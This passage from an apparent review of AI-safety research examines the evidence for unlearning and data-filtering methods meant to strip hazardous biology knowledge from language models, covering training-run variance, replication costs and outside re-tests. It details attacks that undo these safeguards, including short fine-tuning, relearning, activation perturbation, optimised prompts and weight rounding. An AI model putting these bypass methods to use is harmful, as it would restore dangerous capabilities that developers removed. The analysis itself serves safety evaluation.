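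Funding can bias what gets published. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams list funding that favours positive outcomes among the reasons negative results seldom appear. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of Chen and colleagues' study because it could use the method in its own products, although they did report that one of their filters slightly raised the score it was meant to lower. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors that the *Deep Ignorance* team used to develop its filters.

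### The training run is the unit

A test with 1,273 questions gives a fairly precise score for the model tested. A removal claim, however, is usually that filtering the data in a certain way will produce a model that lacks the capability. To support that claim, researchers need to know how much the score would change if they trained the model again. Adding questions doesn't show this, because they all go to the same model.

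O'Brien and colleagues list one released pretrained model for each filter setting. They list only one end-of-pretraining checkpoint for each pretraining filter, so the four models that combine their strong and weak filters probably branch from two pretraining runs. They compared all four with the same matched, unfiltered model. If chance had put that model's score two points too high, every filter would look two points better than it is.

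The paper's error bars for attacks through prompts or internal activations show only the variation over three repeats of the attack. For relearning, the shaded bands show the standard deviation of four fine-tuning runs, all of which started from the same pretrained model. Chen and colleagues report two WMDP scores 2.9 points apart, each given as ±0.4 points, but do not explain what the ±0.4 measures or how many runs it is based on.

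Repeating only the later training can badly understate how much results vary. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) pretrained BERT, an older text model from Google, several times, then fine-tuned each copy five times and scored the results on a measure of gender bias. The average scores for the pretrained copies had a spread of ±0.11, compared with the roughly ±0.05 expected if differences between pretraining runs had no effect.

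*Deep Ignorance* ran each setting once. Two of its filtered models differ by design only in the filter for the annealing stage, yet one scored 47.3% and the other 54.1% on LAMBADA, a reading test unrelated to biology. The weaker filter may have kept more useful text, or the difference may be noise, and one run of each model isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### How much training runs vary

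The best evidence at a comparable size comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), in which Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was 0.57 points on MMLU, 0.80 on ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,165 questions, and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100.

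These models all saw their data in the same order, but that probably doesn't understate the variation by much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models while varying the starting weights, the data order, or both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of chance alone produces nearly all of the spread.

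An error margin calculated from the number of questions can't replace measuring the variation between runs. In Madaan and colleagues' runs, the 95% margin calculated this way was generally well above the standard deviation between runs, though the ratio varied a lot from test to test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite. Repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds produced variation roughly twice the ±3.4 points that a 1,000-question test would suggest. The paper concludes that its researchers had been reporting differences too small for them to measure reliably.

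Average scores can also hide differences between training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but models that differed only in their seed showed just moderate agreement on individual questions, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with the same score may therefore answer different questions correctly, which matters if the concern is a few particular facts. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were also outliers, with sudden spikes in their loss during training.

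None of these studies measured WMDP. Of the benchmarks they did measure, ARC-Challenge is the closest to WMDP's biology section in format and length, and its results suggest a spread of around 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model that guessed independently on 1,273 four-option questions would vary by a similar amount, about 1.2 points between runs. A spread of 2 points is a reasonable pessimistic assumption.

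### How many runs are enough

Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and $d$ the true difference between filtered and unfiltered models. With $n$ runs in each arm of the experiment, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for $n$ gives

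$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

For an effect of 2.9 points, the size Anthropic reported, the formula gives 1.9 runs per arm, or about 2, if the spread is 1 point. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of runs, so a spread of 2 points gives 7.5, or about 8.

The answer of 2 is too low, because the formula treats $s$ as known. A team with two runs per arm has to estimate it from four numbers. The usual test, Student's t, accounts for this by requiring a gap of 4.3 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, which lowers the chance of detecting the effect from about 80% to about 37%. Three runs per arm raise it to 76%, and four to 92%. With eight runs per arm and a spread of 2 points, the chance drops only slightly, to about 77%.

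The formula also assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve, and a few runs are too few to check this. If large models produced outliers as often as the 410-million-parameter models in PolyPythias, an experiment with four runs would have a 59% chance of including at least one, which would make up half the data in a two-run arm.

With one run per arm, a study can't estimate the run-to-run standard deviation $s$, so readers have to take a value from elsewhere. The gap between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points if $s$ is 1, and 2.8 if $s$ is 2. A 2.9-point effect could therefore be twice that standard deviation or about equal to it. The differences in *Deep Ignorance* are less likely to be noise. On the questions that models can't answer from the options alone, the four filtered models scored 6 to 9 points below the unfiltered one, which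 is more than twice the standard deviation even if $s$ is 2.

Repeating a training run can reverse some findings. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies a short warm-up on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. Because of the cost, it ran most settings once, but it ran the most important one, at 3 billion parameters, with three seeds. The effect on each category of practical task had the same sign in all three runs. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that the warm-up helped or that it hurt.

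### What the runs would cost

Cost is the usual reason for running each setting only once. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, puts the cost of 25 seeds at about $10 million and trains one copy of each model instead. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the senior author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that so little public research involves pretraining for a similar reason, though AI companies do have the money.

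Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 15,632 processor hours on Nvidia H100s, or five days on the team's 128 processors. Five runs in each of two arms would take 156,320 processor hours.

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices:

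| Runs per arm | H100 hours, both arms | At the transaction price | At the advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62,528 | $171,000 | $221,000 |
| 5 | 156,320 | $428,000 | $552,000 |
| 8 | 250,112 | $685,000 | $883,000 |

The contract for all of the original project's pretraining cost $476,000. Comparing one filter with no filter five times would cost about as much as the whole original study, before salaries and failed runs. GPU rental prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, reported a recent 40% rise for H100s.

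The relearning tests take far less computing time than pretraining. Each took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two processors, so four tests on each of ten models would add less than 1% to the processor hours. This helps explain why researchers repeat the attacks and not the pretraining.

To make replication cheaper, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that publicly funded computing centres give researchers access. Another way to save money is to run many pretraining experiments inside a single training run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk (2026) do in *Train Once, Answer All*. Their checks found negligible interference between the experiments. Filtering doesn't fit this design perfectly, because one model can't be trained both with and without the same documents. But two models, each with a different subject filtered out, could each serve as the other's unfiltered comparison. Experiments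 inside one run still share its random variation, so the design lets a team study more questions for the same money but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to answer each one.

Researchers can estimate the spread between runs with less compute by repeating only the end of training. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but scores on one of them, a test of common sense, ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three copies shared most of their training, so the true spread is probably larger. A removal claim also depends on one narrow test, so it lacks the stability of a ten-test average.

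### Whether small models can stand in

Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the text, costs about a hundredth as much, and ten runs would cost less than $6,000 at either price above. If small models behaved like large ones, replication would cost very little.

Some evidence suggests that findings from small models hold for larger ones. In PolyPythias, models' internal representations developed in much the same way at every size, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones, at least up to 410 million parameters. Lee and colleagues tested data filtering on models of at most 500 million parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues reached similar conclusions with models about 14 times as large.

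The main obstacle is that a small model may learn too little for a filter to make any difference. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models still scored at chance on MMLU after 210 billion tokens. Their 13-billion-parameter model, trained for longer, rose above chance quite suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. WMDP has the same four-option format. If the unfiltered twin scores at chance on it, the filtered model will too, whether or not the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by training their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on the biology questions.

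Switching to a cloze test helps. The scorer checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of lettered options. On the cloze version of MMLU, the same 7-billion-parameter models averaged 37.5%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. Madaan and colleagues recommend this format for experiments on pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues used a version of it for 1,076 of the WMDP questions, so a team with small models could do the same.

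Even a better test wouldn't show how the effect changes with model size. A larger model might infer the removed information from the remaining data, which a small model can't do, and then small-scale results would overstate the filter's effect. They could also understate it. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, describes a filter that removes individual tokens on medical subjects. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filter meant that medical knowledge took about 7,000 times as much compute to acquire. Measuring the effect as a multiple of compute allows comparison across model sizes, but a result at one size doesn't establish a trend, and O'Brien and colleagues list scaling trends for filtering as future work.

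A sensible plan would spend part of the budget on many runs at two or three small sizes, to measure the spread of results, catch bugs and see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. The rest would pay for three or four runs per arm at the size the claim is about.

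## Unlearning claims tested again by other teams

Several teams have tested the main unlearning claims of 2024, either by using the developers' released weights or by applying the published methods to open-weight models. Nearly every method they tested left much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

### Two claims from 2024

Li and colleagues recommended RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, only for closed models. Later that year, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to keep working even when an attacker has the weights and fine-tunes them.

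TAR begins with an unlearning step similar to RMU and then rehearses attacks during training. At each step, the training program simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how well the unlearning held, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. With $\theta$ for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

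The first term is large when the attacks succeed, and the second is large when the model loses other abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that when the first term rewarded making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the model learned to raise this error sharply in the first few steps of an attack, while the error in later steps stayed low. They switched to rewarding the model for keeping its predictions as uncertain as possible after the attack. By the end of training, this obstructed the simulated attacks from start to finish.

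The version of the paper that other teams tested claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, across 28 attacks. A revised version lowers this to hundreds of steps and up to 26 attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early on and added others when they found ones that broke intermediate versions of the method. These additions made the test harder, but they also mean that the final method was developed against some of the attacks used to test it.

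### The re-test of TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) from Princeton University and Google tested the developers' released TAR model, a version of Llama 3 8B with biology knowledge unlearned. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which the original paper claimed the model could resist, and checked their implementation with TAR's developers.

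Another team reran three of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model to about 45% on the WMDP biology questions. All three results were reproducible, since they fell within the range of the new runs. But for every attack, the model scored above 60% in the attack's most successful run, close to its score before unlearning.

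An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so a defence has to hold every time. If an attack fails in 80% of runs, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Testing each attack only once can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

Recovery became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used public one, and again when they slightly altered the training settings. The results also depended on the test format. An earlier release of the TAR model had scored about 25% when the evaluators took whichever answer letter the model assigned the highest probability. It scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and had human labellers and GPT-4o find the chosen answer in each reply. TAR's developers had meanwhile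 discovered that biology text had contaminated their retain set, and they released a second model without this weakness.

The second model still held much of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the retain set, which contained other biology text that the model was meant to remember, and its score on the WMDP biology questions largely recovered. That text may have taught the model a few answers, but it did not cover the dangerous subject. They also saw the attacker's error jump in the first steps of some attacks, which Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR resisted those attacks because the jump damaged the model, and that the model had never lost the knowledge.

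The original paper contained early evidence of this. Two of its 28 attacks used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and LoRA largely broke the safeguard. The main results table reported the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. The worst case is more informative than the mean for a security claim, because if two attacks each recovered 40 points and the other 26 recovered nothing, the mean recovery would be under 3 points.

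Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original evaluation had missed:

| Measure | Before TAR | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), % | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming), % | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered), % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

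The last row measures how improbable the wording of the answers is according to another model, GPT-2, so a high number suggests garbled text. The second release, which hid the dangerous knowledge better, often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Both releases also complied with harmful requests more often than the original model did, probably because the extra training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

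Qi and colleagues ran similar tests on a second defence, RepNoise. Its developers said it removed the information a model needs to answer harmful requests, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers. Both re-tests used released models, so they can't show whether another training run of either method would have done better. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder.

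### Training on some facts and testing others

To tell whether a model has recovered unlearned knowledge or learned it anew, researchers normally need to compare it with a model that was never exposed to that knowledge. For a large model, this means another pretraining run. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to tell the difference with less compute.

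One test of unlearning uses facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. Researchers unlearned all of the facts, trained the model further on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Because the first group gives almost no help in guessing the second, if accuracy on the held-out facts rises, they were probably still in the weights, and the further training undid whatever had been suppressing facts of that kind.

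This follows from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to one question, for example whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The removal is complete if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in the other year, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as an approximation.

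They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. In each experiment, they trained on 628 facts and tested on 157. The outcome was a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on held-out facts}}$$

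Both models had the same further training before the test. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected by guessing from both scores leaves 32 points out of 40, or 80%. Random guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 38%.

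Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy, so the result for RMU can't be due to a poor reimplementation. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Three members of that team also worked on the TAR re-test.

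Deeb and Roger tested whether the further training was teaching the held-out answers by inventing random birthdays for random names. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays and trained it on 80% of them. Its best score on the other 20% was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that small difference may come from reporting the highest of many scores.

The birthdays produced an exception. Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on them before unlearning, and the recovery rate was then high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to erase. Studies that plant artificial facts and then unlearn them may therefore overstate how thoroughly a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

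An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back. A peer reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few names were found to appear more than once with different dates, a mistake that rerunning the same code on the same data would have reproduced. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer returned for two of the three methods.

A high recovery rate is good evidence that the model kept the knowledge, but a low rate doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because an unlearning method might suppress each fact separately. Training on some facts would then not restore the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

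### Eight methods under the same attacks

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods in detail, and Qi and colleagues tested two defences. Che and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 65 models made from Llama 3 8B. They trained eight versions with each of eight methods, ranging from light to heavy unlearning, and added TAR's public release. They tried 11 attacks on every model, five using prompts and six altering its weights or activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

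The accuracies on the WMDP biology questions for the best version of four of the methods were:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting recovered two points, so an evaluator with access only to prompts would have judged the method nearly perfect, but the best attack on the model itself recovered 40. For every method that preserved the model's general abilities, at least one attack recovered more than 30 points. A single step of fine-tuning recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

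TAR's best result after an attack was 36%, whereas Qi and colleagues got the released model above 60%. The most likely reason is the length of the attack, since Qi and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. TAR seems to resist only very short attacks, which is much weaker than the original claim. Its poor general ability makes even that resistance less useful.

The results also matter for closed models, whose users can't alter the weights. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran private attacks, whose details were known only to team members affiliated with the institute, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract.

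Che and colleagues' team included developers of RepNoise, of ELM and of the extra training step in a variant of RMU, so it was not fully independent. All three methods failed, and the findings are more credible because researchers have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own work. The main limitations are that every model came from the same base model and that the team trained all but one of them itself. A method might do better with settings chosen by its inventors, although the result for Li and colleagues' own model makes that unlikely for RMU.

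### The picture in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations on the forget set vary a great deal along a few directions, which they call dominant, and only slightly along the many others, which they call minor. They found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant directions and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Using a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses:

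$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, relearning that reverses 90% of the change along the higher-variance direction will reverse only about 2% along the lower-variance one.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the loss, so the unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. It works on top of other methods. In their best version, they combined it with two techniques from Sondej and Yang (2025): MLP Breaking, which pushes some layers' outputs away from their original values, and CIR, which filters dominant components out of the weight updates. They used Deeb and Roger's held-out design on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy in per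 cent after unlearning and again after relearning, with the gap in brackets:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 (26.0) | 26.7 → 49.8 (23.1) |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 (22.5) | 27.9 → 47.6 (19.7) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 (17.0) | 22.1 → 29.7 (7.6) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 (5.7) | 22.8 → 26.4 (3.6) |

These results are much better than those of any method from 2024, and the MMLU score fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7% and 64.5%. But the gap overstates what MCU adds. Without MCU, the cybersecurity score starts at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the later rise may be a return to guessing. MCU shrinks the gap by 11.3 points but lowers the final score, which is what matters to an attacker, by only 5.6 points.

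The biology comparison is even less certain. Deeb and Roger's cleaned version of WMDP has 785 questions on the two subjects together, and Xiao and colleagues filtered it further. A held-out fifth of either subject therefore has fewer than 157 questions, so its score has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. The 3.3-point difference between the final biology scores with and without MCU could easily be chance, but the 21-point advantage over RMU with CIR is too large to easily be chance.

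A small gap after relearning can also mean that the unlearning wrecked the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, developed a way to detect this from the weights. For a collection of texts $C$ and a weight $\theta_i$, they calculate

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. The result is large if small changes to that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts the texts. TRIAGE measures how far these values shift during unlearning on three collections: the forget set, neighbouring text that the model should still know, and general text. Targeted removal should produce a large shift on the forget set and much smaller ones elsewhere.

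Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four models and sorted the results into four classes. These examples are from Llama 3.1 8B with the WMDP forget sets:

| Class | Example | Shift on forget set | Shift on neighbouring text | Shift on general text | Points regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | −0.2 to 0.6 (whole class) |
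| Partly localised | RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 27.4 |
| Mostly collateral | Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 30.2 |
| Globally destructive | Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 0.0 to 1.2 (three methods) |

ATU had barely lowered the score, so there was little to regain, and gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it could not recover. This is why both can appear to have resisted relearning best when the last column is read alone.

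The classes in the table are less certain than they look. For RMU, the margins of error on the first two shifts overlap, so the evidence for "partly localised" is weak. RMU also had no effect on Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it affected neighbouring text at least as much as the forget set. A method that had no effect in this study may have needed stronger settings. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a shift shows only that the weights' sensitivity changed, which could equally reflect suppression or removal.

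RMU has had the most outside testing. Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou all recovered much of the lost accuracy, on several base models. Two outside teams have tested TAR, and Xiao and colleagues, also an outside team, have tested CIR. The figures for MCU, however, come from the team that invented it, as TAR's did in August 2024. Xiao and colleagues released no new model weights, so anyone checking the method has to rebuild the models first.

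### Can the test itself teach the answer?

Most of this evidence depends on giving the model more training or an optimised prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests supply the model with the knowledge they then detect. Two of them, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, had also worked on Che and colleagues' study.

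Feng and colleagues used TOFU, a public set of facts about 200 invented authors, to demonstrate the problem. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers beforehand. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, an evaluator might have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

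There are ten questions for each author, so a training question may have revealed part of the answer to a test question unless the split kept each author's questions together. The model may also have learned patterns in how the wrong options were written. The held-out design relies on the training and test questions being independent, and in either case they were not.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. In an earlier attack, researchers had optimised a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Storing that many correct answers would take about $1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430$ bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The string therefore had room for the answers, but this is weak evidence that it contained them, because the researchers had optimised it on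 fewer than ten questions and the answers to the other 1,290 or so had no obvious source.

Deeb and Roger's design answers much of this objection. They removed near-duplicates and skill-based questions from WMDP, cutting 3,260 questions to 785, and in the birthday control, further training taught the model very little about the held-out dates. But they could run that control only on invented facts, because it requires a model that never learned the facts being tested, and the models had already learned about real history and biology in pretraining.

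Such a control matters more for WMDP than for most tests. A model trained on 80% of its biology questions could learn to pick the longest option, which is often correct, and so answer the rest without knowing any biology. The test on historical dates is more convincing because the options are all years of equal length. When Xiao and colleagues ran it, the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 33.0% to 64.3% after relearning, compared with 68.4% before unlearning. Learning some of the dates seems unlikely to reveal enough about the others to explain a gain that large.

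Feng and colleagues also object that the result depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. After fine-tuning, their unlearned models recovered the original accuracy on WMDP biology when evaluators compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but accuracy did not recover as much when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. With the optimised prompt, the model scored 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. In Qi and colleagues' test of the first TAR release, written replies instead revealed knowledge that scoring by letter had missed. An evaluator who uses only one format can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much knowledge remains.

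Tests that add no relevant information are the least open to the objection that the test itself retaught the model what was removed. One such test fine-tuned RepNoise on 100 harmless examples, so it showed the model no harmful answers. Compression goes further because it involves no new text. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, and both Che and colleagues and Ataee and Triantafillou cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that this can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Rounding can't add knowledge, so whatever returns must already have been in the weights. It probably returns because some unlearning methods change the weights so little that rounding cancels the change. If so, compression would reveal little about methods that change the weights more. Xiao and colleagues left testing MCU against compression to future work.

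## Filtering claims compared across laboratories

Anyone with the weights of an existing model can try an unlearning method on it, but repeating a filtering experiment means pretraining a new model, which few people can afford. Most of the evidence on filtering therefore comes from separate experiments in different laboratories, each with its own data, filter and tests.

### What filtering removed in *Deep Ignorance*

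O'Brien and colleagues compared models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. An unfiltered twin saw all the data. The strong filter relied on the keyword list alone, while the weak filter added a classifier in the annealing stage so that it would delete fewer harmless documents. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
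| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, cloze version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

On the cloze version of WMDP, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but well above it when they could compare the options. Scores on the general tests barely changed, except that the strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. That drop is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs of the same recipe, based on the run-to-run spread that Madaan and colleagues measured, so it may be a small real loss. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities in their abstract, but acknowledge in an appendix a slight one for the strong filter.

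A filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed the exam-style text from which models learn to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, the team gave the unfiltered twin and the weakly filtered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with blocked terms. Both gained about 2 points on the WMDP questions that can't be answered from the options alone, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference.

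The team also used Circuit Breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name Representation Rerouting, to remove the biology knowledge from the unfiltered twin. Before any tampering, unlearning and filtering worked about equally well. Unlearning led to slightly lower multiple-choice scores and filtering to slightly lower cloze scores.

### How the filtered models responded to further training

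Filtering lasted much longer than Circuit Breaking when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the papers that accompany WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the matching unfiltered model. The team estimates filtering's advantage over earlier safeguards at more than a factor of ten.

The contrast was clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged, while the unlearned model's score quickly recovered. Text about unrelated subjects can't have taught the model the answers, so unlearning must have left them in place.

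For a filtered model, unlike an unlearned one, a relearning test measures how much training it takes to teach the subject from scratch, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover apart from whatever the filter missed. The budget of 305 million tokens was large by the standards of the field, where Che and colleagues had stopped at 16 steps and Qi and colleagues at 1,000. But it was only about 0.06% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

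O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that good training text would be harder to obtain, citing the $200,000 cost of making WMDP. But that sum also paid for experts to write and check the questions, so it is a poor estimate of what the text alone would cost. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

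One test of the weights was less favourable. When the team perturbed the models' internal activations, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their cloze scores didn't. The team's guess, which fits the cloze result, is that the perturbation brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the annealing data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two altered versions of the WMDP papers, one subtly wrong and the other close to nonsense. Training on these versions made the models slightly slower to learn from fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice tests. On the other tests it did not help, and it sometimes raised the scores it was meant to lower. The altered papers may have familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary without teaching them any coherent false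 beliefs.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but a user can put it in the prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set. The closed-book version gave the tested model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

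The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the matching unfiltered model. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model prevented it from doing well, because Circuit Breaking disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text regardless of its source. The combination also did better than either defence alone against prompts with worked examples and against perturbed activations. But every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract. Filtering plus unlearning therefore supports a claim about how a model behaves while its weights are unchanged, but does little to protect an open-weight model whose users can combine the two attacks.

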